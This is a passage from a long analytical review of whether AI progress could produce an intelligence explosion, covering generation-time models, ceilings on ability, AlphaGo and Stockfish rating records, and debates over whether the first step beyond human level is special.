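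Anyone who lived through both would get the labels the wrong way round. The theorem sorts series by what happens in the limit, which is of little use to people who worry about the next ten years. But it does correct the common inference that growth faster than every exponential must be singular. That is true of the usual smooth equations. However, Ord points out that if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and its monthly growth kept rising in this way, it would never become infinite.

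### When improvements overlap

AI companies work on many improvements at once rather than finishing one generation before starting the next, which again raises Leitl's objection that there are no iterations. Ord concedes that some feedback loops have no clear generations, and defines generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once, meaning how long an improvement takes to help produce another.

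Babies are born every second, but a human generation lasts decades because a baby takes that long to become a parent. Similarly, if a company has 52 teams that each spend a year on an improvement, and one team finishes each week, improvements arrive weekly. But the team that finishes this week started a year ago with the tools of that time. If teams adopt new tools only between projects, a gain still takes a year to contribute to another gain.

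A fixed delay also rules out singular growth in a model without separate generations. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept Jones's equation smooth but assumed that today's research force consists of the AI that existed some fixed time ago, since new models take time to deploy. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on the current state of the art. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, prevents singular growth for every value of the returns parameter r. During each delay period, the size of the workforce depends only on AI that existed before the period began, so progress in that period is finite.

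Growth remains extremely fast even with a delay. Li and colleagues use an r of about 1.39, from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others. With no delay and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, ability becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the *number* of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If ability had doubled 10 times by some date, it would have doubled about 20 times half a year later and about 40 times a year later.

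Li and colleagues' main model, which has no delay, does explode. Separate improvements arrive at random, and each makes the next likely to arrive sooner. If every improvement doubles ability, the first takes 4.5 months on average and each later one takes about 24% less time than the one before, which adds up to 19 months. This agrees with Ord's theorem, because the waiting times shrink toward zero and have a finite total. Larger steps make the date of the explosion less predictable. There is a 90% chance that it comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months if each improvement adds 1% to ability, and between 9.7 and 31.9 months if each doubles it. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

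So overlap alone does not defeat Ord's argument. The argument would fail if gains could feed back by a route with no minimum delay, and Li and colleagues' proof does not cover systems that have such a route alongside the slow one. If the 52 teams could install one another's improvements halfway through their projects, one gain might contribute to another within days. Some delay would remain even then, because running a program takes time, so a literal infinity still seems out of the question. But the delay could be too short for people to notice.

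### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They vary enormously depending on what is being improved. Hardware takes longest, with decades needed to design a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. Improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Later training that rewards a model for correct answers starts from a pretrained model, so a company can improve this training without repeating the longest stage. Scaffolds, the programs and tools around a model that let it work as an agent, take the least time, since an AI can redesign them in seconds.

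Ord argues that the quick loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they don't establish that the floor on generation time is very low. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some improvements, but they should soon run out because the model itself never changes. In the terms of his theorem, the scaffold loop has short generation times, but its increments add up to a finite total. This argument is plausible but rests on judgement, and it would be weaker if a model could also retrain itself with little compute.

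If each generation takes at least some minimum time, the size of the steps determines how intelligence grows in the long run. Constant absolute steps give linear growth, and constant proportional steps give exponential growth. If the steps grow even in percentage terms, growth is faster than exponential, but intelligence never becomes infinite in a finite time.

The minimum time a generation takes matters at least as much as the shape of the growth curve. If every generation is 10% better than the last, ability grows exponentially whether a generation takes a year or a day. But over one year, it grows by 10% if each generation takes a year, about threefold if each takes a month, 142-fold if each takes a week, and by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if each takes a day.

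Ord considers constant proportional steps quite plausible, and expects that an explosion built from them would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation, so the growth rate climbs and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth settles into a much steeper exponential.
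4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The second phase is the one that could look like a singularity. In a made-up example, each generation improves ability by 10%, the first takes 12 months, and each takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. With a minimum of one month, the speed-up ends after about nine years and two months, when ability has risen nearly tenfold. At ten years, when ability would have become infinite without the minimum, it is 23 times its starting level and roughly tripling every year. Until the minimum is reached, the record of progress is the same in both versions.

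Ord stresses that none of this makes a fast rise safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the steps themselves, companies would make a decade of progress each year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to react to each step.

Measurements of ability over time are not enough on their own to tell whether successive generations are improving by larger steps or just arriving sooner. Forethought's paper suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

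## Ceilings on ability and the record of superhuman game programs

In the last of Ord's four phases, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off. Any series of improvements that approaches a ceiling must end in shrinking steps, because only a limited number of steps of a given size fit below it.

The steps can grow for a long time before a ceiling makes them shrink. In one model in the Forethought paper, a braking term that is negligible at first grows with the square of ability until it cancels all further growth. If each generation would gain 10% without the braking term, and the ceiling is 10,000, a generation at level 100 gains 9.9 points, one at 1,000 gains 90, and one at 5,000 gains 250. The gains then fall to 90 points at 9,000 and 9.9 points at 9,900. In percentage terms they shrink from the start, but a test could easily miss the difference between 10% and 9.9%.

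Humans could be anywhere on this curve. If they are at 100, later generations can reach almost 100 times the human level, but if they are at 9,900, later generations can gain only about 1%. So a ceiling does not mean the steps will shrink soon after machines overtake people.

### Where a ceiling might come from

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might level off long before it reached perfect intelligence, though discussions of the subject sometimes assume it would stop only there. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling.

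The highest ceiling is the limit of reasoning itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. The next highest is the limit on how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, and a mind that used all of them might be more intelligent than a mind that used one. But reaching the others would take a very long time. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed occupies a growing sphere, so its territory grows only eightfold each time its age doubles.

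The other four ceilings could be much lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use a computer much less efficiently than some other kind of program. Training data may run short, because written records leave out a lot of context and many skills that are hard to put into words. A series of AIs may also stall early because of a limitation in the one that started it.

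A new kind of chip or program could remove some of these ceilings. Successive generations would then improve by shrinking steps as they approached each ceiling, and by a large step when someone found a way past it. Shrinking steps are therefore evidence that a ceiling is near, but it may not be the final one.

### Speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal intelligence score, asks whether a rapid rise in computing power would also be a rapid rise in intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their world speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the inhabitants acting too fast to follow. Computing speed has risen rapidly, but neither group has seen anyone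 become more intelligent.

The extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants. Each would be as limited as before, though a larger society might invent things faster. Hutter is unsure whether the society as a whole would become much more intelligent. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but the effect may not continue without limit as colonies grow.

If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, the minds have more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

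Hutter then asks whether intelligence has an upper limit, starting with games. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to learn, and no amount of speed or intelligence can improve on it. In principle, a computer could also play chess perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game. No feasible computer could do this, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

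A change of scale can make perfect play look infinitely good, as in Ord's example of reliability. If perfect chess scores 1 and a program scores I, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter does not count this as a real intelligence explosion, because a program that scores 0.999 is already almost as good as a perfect one.

The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter leaves open whether intelligence in it has a limit. The universal score does have a limit, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. But a tiny advantage might decide which of the agents close to that limit survives or gains power, much as a split second can decide a race, though Hutter calls this analogy weak. He sees no good argument that humans are close to the top. He doubts that they are nearly perfect at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out.

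He concludes that this century may bring an explosion in speed, but not necessarily one in intelligence. He also finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing implausible, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and later estimates of the returns parameter r are too close to 1 to settle the question.

### What greater ability can achieve

A mind may keep improving while the results of its work improve much less. Weather forecasting is an example, because small differences in today's conditions grow into large differences later. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds about 20 more.

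Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the accuracy of US temperature forecasts with the computing power used to produce them. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a reduction of about a third of a degree. At that rate, another billionfold increase would eliminate the error. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the gains must shrink at some point, however good the forecaster becomes.

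In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed such limits under the name "marginal returns to intelligence". The term refers to how much more a task yields when whoever does it becomes more intelligent. Amodei listed five things that can hold results back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow
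- a lack of data
- the complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones
- laws, habits and other constraints that come from people
- the laws of physics

He expected that intelligence would eventually find ways around many of these limits. For example, researchers might invent a laboratory test to replace a slow animal experiment. He guessed that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That would be about ten times the normal pace, even though he imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and worked at 10 to 100 times human speed.

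Davidson later made a similar argument, that better AI researchers would get more out of each experiment. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of how quickly such workarounds would appear. In 2026 Ord named some of the same obstacles, including experiments and chaos, but counted them as limits of intelligence itself. This difference affects the size of the steps. A new generation whose weather forecasts are hardly better may still be a large step up if a step means better reasoning, but a small one if it means better results.

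Ord also mentions unbalanced games, in which a player who starts too far behind loses to any competent opponent. Even at noughts and crosses, which is a fair game, nobody can force a win against someone who knows how to draw. Games also provide researchers with the clearest records of programs far better than any human.

### Four versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a series of programs from the AI company DeepMind that play the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four versions on the same scale, giving each five seconds per move. The steps and odds below follow from these ratings.

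| Version | Record | Elo rating | Step | Odds of beating the version before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 | | |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 31 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Master | won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals, January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 627 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | learned without human games, October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 6.6 to 1 |

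The last step is the smallest, but the steps do not shrink steadily. A chart from DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, an earlier program by another developer, at about 1,900, so the step up to AlphaGo Fan was roughly 1,200 points. *Truth from Zero* (2017) estimates that AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which would put the best humans at about the level of AlphaGo Lee. If so, only two of the steps are beyond the human level, too few to show a trend.

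The largest step in the table seems to come from a better kind of program. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Master needed only four. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new designs of the neural network that judges positions and suggests moves, and found that one change added more than 600 points and another about 600. AlphaGo Master had both changes, and their combined gain is about as large as its whole lead over AlphaGo Lee.

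Silver and colleagues warned that learning from human experts may impose a ceiling on a program's ability. AlphaGo Zero removed that possible limit by learning only from games against itself. For comparison, they trained another network to imitate expert moves. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

People designed all four versions, but AlphaGo Zero's training was also a series in which each player helped to create the next. The current champion played games against itself in batches of 25,000. The network learned from these games to predict the winner and the moves the champion had chosen after looking ahead. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the champion and took its place only if it won more than 55% of them.

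A 55% score corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, so this rule sets a minimum size for each improvement, like the δ in Chalmers's argument. The longest training run lasted 40 days and 3.1 million training steps, enough for about 3,100 challengers. If each had been 35 points stronger than the last, the rating would have risen by more than 100,000 points. The final rating was 5,185, so most challengers must have failed. Setting a minimum improvement did not ensure that the next challenger would achieve it.

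This training also shows how speed can turn into ability. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055, and looking ahead added 2,130 points. During training, the network learned to choose immediately the moves that its predecessor had found by a long search, then searched again from this better starting point. Walsh's dog gains nothing from thinking faster because it has no method for turning extra thought into better chess.

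### Chess programs and the effect of draws

The record for chess is longer. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have been improving since 2008. The table shows how much each main version gained on the one before. The first three columns of gains come from Computer Chess Index (2026). Each player has 8 seconds plus a little extra per move in its fast games, a minute in its medium games, and almost two and a half minutes in its slow games. The last column gives some of the gains that Stockfish's developers announced from their own tests.

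| Version | Released | Fast games | Medium games | Slow games | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 51 | 10 | 88 | |
| 10 | November 2018 | 46 | 33 | −4 | |
| 11 | January 2020 | 29 | 61 | 47 | 50 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 168 | 105 | 90 | |
| 13 | February 2021 | 37 | 46 | 10 | |
| 14 | July 2021 | 46 | 22 | 23 | |
| 15 | April 2022 | 52 | 49 | 36 | 36 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 54 | 2 | 22 | up to 50 |
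| 17 | September 2024 | 7 | 10 | 17 | up to 46 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 31 | 10 | 27 | up to 46 |
| 19 | 2026 | | | | up to 44 |

Individual engine ratings are imprecise. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), which rated Stockfish 15 on 480 games, put it 17 points above version 14 but gave it the same rating as version 13. Stockfish's developers say that measuring such small differences accurately usually takes tens of thousands of games.

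Version 12 made the largest gain at all three speeds. Stockfish had judged positions by hand-written rules until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for the task. Version 12 gained 168 points in fast games, after three steps of 51, 46 and 29 points that would have suggested progress would soon stop. The hand-written rules had been approaching their limit, but chess still had plenty of room for improvement.

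Since then, the steps in the Index's medium games have shrunk from around 40 points to 10 or less. The developers' tests show much steadier gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for both Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18, and 44 for Stockfish 19.

Draws explain much of the disagreement. When two top programs start from a balanced position, especially in slower games, almost every game is a draw. Stockfish's developers give the example of a program that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It has clearly outplayed its opponent, but its score of 58.5% gives it a lead of only 60 Elo points. If the draws were excluded, its lead would be 391 points.

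Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from positions that favour one side and letting each program play both sides. In one-minute games, Stockfish's *Useful data* puts version 17 ahead of version 14 by 164 points from such positions, but by only 72 points from balanced ones.

A measure based on thinking time avoids this problem. To match version 17, version 14 needs about six times as long when version 17 has ten seconds for a game, and about 16 times as long when it has a minute. The factor of 16 is four doublings of efficiency in the 38 months between the two releases, or one every nine and a half months. So Stockfish was still improving quickly at finding good moves, even though this made little difference to its results from balanced positions.

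Draws only partly explain the shrinking gains. *time odds matches*, a page of test results, reports how much different programs gained when their time doubled from one second to two. A program rated about 3,600 gained 68 points, one rated 3,650 gained 52, and Stockfish 14, rated about 3,700, gained 38. The share of draws rose from 73% to 84% across the three. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, an online discussion, one contributor found that leaving out draws makes such a decline much smaller but does not remove it. Stockfish's developers also measured the gain from looking one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately. On a scale that adjusts for draws, going from eight moves to nine added 289 points, while going from 17 to 18 added 105.

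### What each gain cost

The size of each step in a record like this depends on how much computing goes into it. Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. On average, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. For Go programs since 1990, the gain was 246 points. Doubling the computing therefore added about 73 points in either game, and a gain of 100 points required about 2.6 times the computing.

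Looking further ahead takes much more computing because the possibilities multiply. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 lines of play, and looking six moves ahead means considering a million. Computing for chess grew exponentially, by 38% a year, while ratings rose steadily, by about 38 points a year. If computing had grown by the same absolute amount each year, the yearly rating gains would have shrunk.

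A gain of 400 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by ten, took about 45 times as much computing, so returns to computing diminished even when measured in odds.

Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but this probably understates the importance of better software. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the 88% includes software changes that used the extra computing power. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later.

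In Go, computing power explains only 49% of the variation in programs' playing strength. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that gain would have required about 750,000 times as much computing power, but AlphaGo Zero ran on a twelfth as many chips as AlphaGo Lee.

### How close the programs are to perfect play

Programs have reached the ceiling on ability at checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program Chinook could then play it without losing. A later program might use less computation or set better traps for human opponents, but it could not do better against a perfect player.

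Chess as a whole is unsolved, but databases give the correct result for every position with six or fewer pieces. Stockfish's developers tested how much the program gains by consulting them. Version 11 gained about 16 rating points, version 15 gained 3, and version 17.1 showed no detectable gain in 50,000 games. Stockfish now plays these endings so well that knowing the correct result no longer measurably improves its performance.

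In chess, rating gains seem to have shrunk mainly near the ceiling. From 2016 to early 2020, decades after programs had overtaken the best humans, Stockfish still gained between 33 and 41 points a year in the Index's ratings, about the same as the average since 1957. From April 2022 to January 2026, it gained between 6 and 24 points a year. The decline is much smaller when games start from unbalanced positions, which lead to fewer draws. But computing power grew exponentially for most of this history, so the steady gains do not mean that a fixed amount of computing would have brought equal gains.

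These programs' lead over humans is hard to measure. Thompson and colleagues compare a Stockfish rating of 3,547 with 2,882, the highest rating any human has achieved. But the two ratings come from different groups of players. Stockfish's developers say that rating the program on the human scale is almost impossible, because a human would need to play against it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

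Nobody knows how far AlphaGo Zero was from perfect play in Go. Its step of 327 Elo points might have been small because the ceiling was near, or because two strong versions happened to be similar.

### From board games to general intelligence

Machines can improve unusually easily at Go and chess because the rules are exact, both players can see everything, and the score shows who did better. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games in its first three days of training, about 19 per second. According to a World Economic Forum article (2017), Go lacks the messiness of most practical problems, and this kind of training needs an accurate simulation. A machine learning medicine or politics this way would have far fewer chances to test its ideas.

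Thompson and colleagues found similar returns to computing in other fields. For programs that predict how proteins fold, ten times as much computing went with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, which has room for only about 15 such gains. In BP's offshore oil exploration, ten times as much computing went with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells. But for a fixed amount of computing, that share fell by about 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. The evidence is thin, since it covers only five protein-folding programs and one oil company, but it suggests that games are not the only field that needs exponentially more computing.

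Chess programs do not do the research that improves them, so their record, like that of computer chips, lacks the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. Stockfish's shrinking steps are therefore evidence only about how quickly improvements to chess programs become harder to find. AlphaGo Zero's training had some of this feedback, since better versions of the program produced better games to learn from, but the network's design and the training method stayed fixed.

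A general intelligence would also have more to work on than a single game. Hutter notes that Deep Blue could only play chess, while people can do well in a wide range of situations. A mind with little left to improve in chess could turn to a harder problem, or to one that nobody had thought of. Its steps in each field might shrink as it approached perfection there, while the number of fields in which it could do useful work kept growing.

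## Whether the first step beyond humans differs from the later ones

Nothing in the record of chess programs suggests that the human level is special, but chess programs do not design their successors. A machine that could redesign itself might make a one-time gain at the human level.

The steps could come in at least three orders, one of which is a large first step followed by smaller ones. Every mind so far has depended on a brain that it could not redesign, that had to fit inside a skull, and that died with its owner. A machine that could rewrite its own workings might escape all these limits at once, in a step larger than the gap between humans and other animals. Its successors could improve on the result, but those limits would already be gone, so their steps would be smaller.

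Another possibility is that the first step is modest and later steps add up to something vast. Kessell-Haak leaned towards this when he doubted that the first generation would be as far above humans as humans are above insects. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, nobody knows of a reason why building minds should suddenly get much harder just above the human level. There is no obvious reason why it should suddenly get easier, either. The human level may seem special only because people are at that level. In September 1998 posts on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Michael Lorrey argued that observers always regard their own level as the human one, so the great change always seems to lie ahead.

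Humans may already have crossed the only important threshold in intelligence. If so, later machines would think faster and remember more, but people could in principle understand any idea the machines had.

### Reasons to expect a great leap

Vernor Vinge expected a very large first step. He argued in his 1993 essay that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought computers that ran such trials much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. In the 1998 posts he put the likely change at about the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or (with a smiley) a goldfish. He did not say that later changes would be smaller.

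He also thought the nature of the first step would depend on how people achieved it. An upload, meaning a copy of a human brain in software, could run much faster than the original, which would make it seem superhuman to outsiders. But even if it lived for ever, it would stay within the limits of the original design, so its intelligence would be almost the same in kind as a human's.

In 1998 Yudkowsky also predicted a "sharp snap upwards" that would carry a machine quickly past the human level, because a machine with all the human abilities would have the speed and accuracy of ordinary software too. He imagined Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have the answer a fraction of a second later, after a search through a million moves. Yudkowsky expected the snap to halt only at a level where the machine could rapidly build itself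 new hardware, so he was not predicting that later steps would be mere refinements.

One of Yudkowsky's examples suggests why such a leap might not repeat. Suppose the first working design is so wasteful that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once the machine becomes as efficient as a brain, its old abilities take up only 1% of its hardware, and the rest is free for new ones. It can make that gain only once. If the first design instead ran on a tenth of a brain's power, with no hardware to spare, it might stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power, for at most ten years by his guess. The size of the first step would therefore depend partly on how inefficient the first design was.

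Yudkowsky also raised an argument for Max More's view that the first step is unusually hard: humans all have roughly the same intelligence, so any improving mind might get stuck at the human level. He replied that genes and growing nerve cells, rather than people, wire human brains, and that any limit this process has reached need not apply to a human-level designer. His reply removes a reason to expect a barrier at the human level, without supporting the idea of a leap there.

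There might also be several thresholds. Yudkowsky suggested that a breakthrough leads to a series of big gains, then to slow optimisation until the next breakthrough, and gave the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as an example. In the exchange *AI big wins* (1998), Hanson argued that easy improvements also come first among changes to a program's basic architecture. Yudkowsky replied that this applies to one programmer's list of ideas, whereas a self-improving machine passes through a succession of levels. If each new level brings new ideas, the steps might be 20, 5, 2 and then 20 again, and an observer who saw only the first three would wrongly conclude that the large steps were over.

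### What insects and chimpanzees can predict

Comparisons with animals suggest a distance between minds, but they mostly describe how much the lesser mind understands of the greater one. Finney questioned the insect comparison that he had brought up. Insects may understand nothing, so their failure to understand people is not special. They do have a simple built-in model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals. It treats a human as a possible threat, and it is right often enough, since some people do chase butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have models no richer than that, yet they have thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

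That is a good answer to anyone who says that people could know nothing about such minds, but it does not show how far above humans they would be. A butterfly would use the same manoeuvre to escape a child, a cow or a posthuman, so its success against the child is almost no evidence of how large the gap between them is.

Kessell-Haak thought that caged chimpanzees can predict their keepers to some extent within the cage but cannot understand their motives at all. This comparison better fits a modest first step beyond humans, because it treats the greater mind as having the same abilities to a greater degree.

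Hanson saw a different problem with ants, which is that they have no interface through which people could offer them work. Ants could pick up the dust in a chalked area, and people would love them if they could be hired to do it for a cup of syrup. Pieces of software are usually much dumber than ants but have brighter prospects, because other programs can call on them. People can take instructions on almost any subject, so if posthumans found them useless, it would probably be because something else did the work better or more cheaply. On this view, part of the distance between ants and people comes from language, which a mind can acquire only once.

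Another weakness of the chimpanzee comparison is that it rests on one case, in which humans are smarter than chimpanzees and dominate them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them, and that the smartest animal in a place does not generally control it. Human dominance therefore looks more like the result of crossing a divide than of taking one more step up a scale. The essay leaves open whether there is another divide above humans.

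### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

In the September posts of Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that people had already created superhuman intelligence. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. The market assembles large organisations for purposes such as fighting a world war or sending people to the Moon, and dissolves them when they are no longer needed. A chief executive's decisions draw on far more thinking than any one person could do alone. Sullivan credited this intelligence to language, money, writing and law. He thought direct links between brains would transform life for individuals, but above the human level they would mainly bring efficiency, with lower training costs and perhaps more honesty.

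He was right about tasks that people can divide among themselves, and Genewein and colleagues likewise use large organisations as their standard for superintelligence. But adding people helps less when a task is hard to divide. In 1999 Kasparov played chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. As Yudkowsky recounts, Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

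A crowd can therefore be superhuman at building airliners and still lose to one exceptional person at chess. A company can hire the best people available but cannot copy them or design better ones. A machine that could do either would have an ability that Sullivan's firms lack.

Sullivan also pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design a faster one. He doubted that anyone could build the chips of 1998 without using earlier chips, or at least not in two years. He expected computers to take over more of the work but saw no reason why progress should become explosive instead of exponential. The history of chips gives his view some support, although the engineers had the same kind of brain throughout.

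### The growth of hominid brains

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted an average of 86 billion neurons in four human brains, and estimated about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. The human brain is a little over three times as large by either measure. Size alone does not explain the difference in intelligence, since an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons. Nearly all of those are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has fewer than six billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's.

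In the fossil record, average brain size grew from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, four million years ago, to around 900 in *Homo erectus*, which appeared two million years ago, and 1,350 in modern humans, who appeared about 300,000 years ago, though each average covers a wide range. Taken at face value, both steps added 450 cubic centimetres over roughly two million years, an increase of 100% in the first step and 50% in the second.

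Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that this history shows no steep diminishing returns. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, evolution should have taken perhaps ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Natural selection works through random changes without foresight, and its methods stayed much the same throughout. Yudkowsky reasoned that if such a process kept getting good returns on intelligence, a mind that reinvested its gains in improving itself should progress faster and faster.

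His other argument concerns the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total in humans. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution would have favored smaller brains that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

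Yudkowsky conceded that this gives little idea of how large the returns were. But it counts against the claim that equal gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, because a brain a hundred times larger was not necessary. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, however, which suggests that further growth in brain size no longer gave an advantage by then. Difficult births might explain why heads stopped growing, though some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Yudkowsky accepted that either the survival value of more thought or the amount of thought gained from a larger brain may have levelled off.

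He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably become stronger over time. If selection kept getting stronger while brains improved only at a steady pace, each step must have been harder than the last. Yudkowsky judged that his conclusion still held after this correction, but the correction makes a steady pace much weaker evidence of steady returns.

According to Yudkowsky, the record is also biased because it comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. On planets where it never evolved, nobody exists to study the fossils. Suppose that evolution must complete two steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable, and that the chance of completing each in that time is one in 10 for the first and one in 1,000 for the second. A step that is unlikely to happen in the available time is about equally likely to happen at any moment within it. So on the few planets where both steps happen,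 each takes about a third of the available time on average. Observers there would see an even pace and might conclude that the steps were equally hard, although the second was a hundred times less likely.

This bias matters less for the hominid record than for the history of life as a whole. If a planet is habitable for six billion years, two such unlikely steps would usually be more than a billion years apart, and the chance that they fall within four million years of each other is about one in 750. Hominids went from *Australopithecus* to modern humans in less than four million years, so the later steps were probably not so unlikely once the process had begun, though getting it started may still have been extremely unlikely. Hominids also had a much earlier deadline than the planet did, because their line could have died out at any time.

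Even without these problems, the record covers only steps up to the human level, all produced by natural selection. It is some evidence against rapidly shrinking steps, but it cannot show what happens when a mind first redesigns itself.

### Language and accumulated culture

A rival explanation is that culture accounts for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Modern humans had brains much like today's for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed, and for even longer before anyone wrote. So the Moon landing is a poor measure of what a bigger brain achieves by itself.

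The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues at length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans learn from one another so reliably that knowledge builds up over many generations. He cites tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, and were far ahead only in learning from others. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises more of the evidence. Chimpanzees outperform people on some tests of working memory. Most people can learn to use Arabic numerals, but few could have invented them. European explorers died in places where the local people lived well, and some isolated populations that became too small lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Culture also changed the body. Prepared food made large stomachs unnecessary and left more energy for the brain, which made more culture possible.

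In 1998 Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that a self-improving AI would not be the first system to improve itself, because human cultures were already as "self-enhancing" as anyone could want. Human genes had changed little in 50,000 years, but cultures had changed a great deal, and people can choose what to teach their children.

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that chimpanzees were bad at making technology and passing on knowledge because evolution was not selecting them for either, and that human abilities rose quickly once selection favoured these skills. He expected no comparable jump in AI, because developers try to make every system useful.

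If culture was the threshold, the first machine beyond humans cannot cross it again, because it starts with everything people have written down. Its advantage is that it can add to that faster. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, and are perhaps 1% of the way past it rather than 99%. He argued that people pass on skills slowly and incompletely, whereas a machine could make thousands of copies of its best mind and transfer whole skills between them.

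He then gave the counterargument that sharing the first 1% of knowledge might be the most valuable. A thousand people who pass on 1% of what they know might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might not outdo a hundred million who pass on 1%. However, the printing press improved the sharing of knowledge long after writing began, and the Industrial Revolution followed. It is therefore hard to believe that all the large gains came at the start, though printing was only one of many changes in those centuries.

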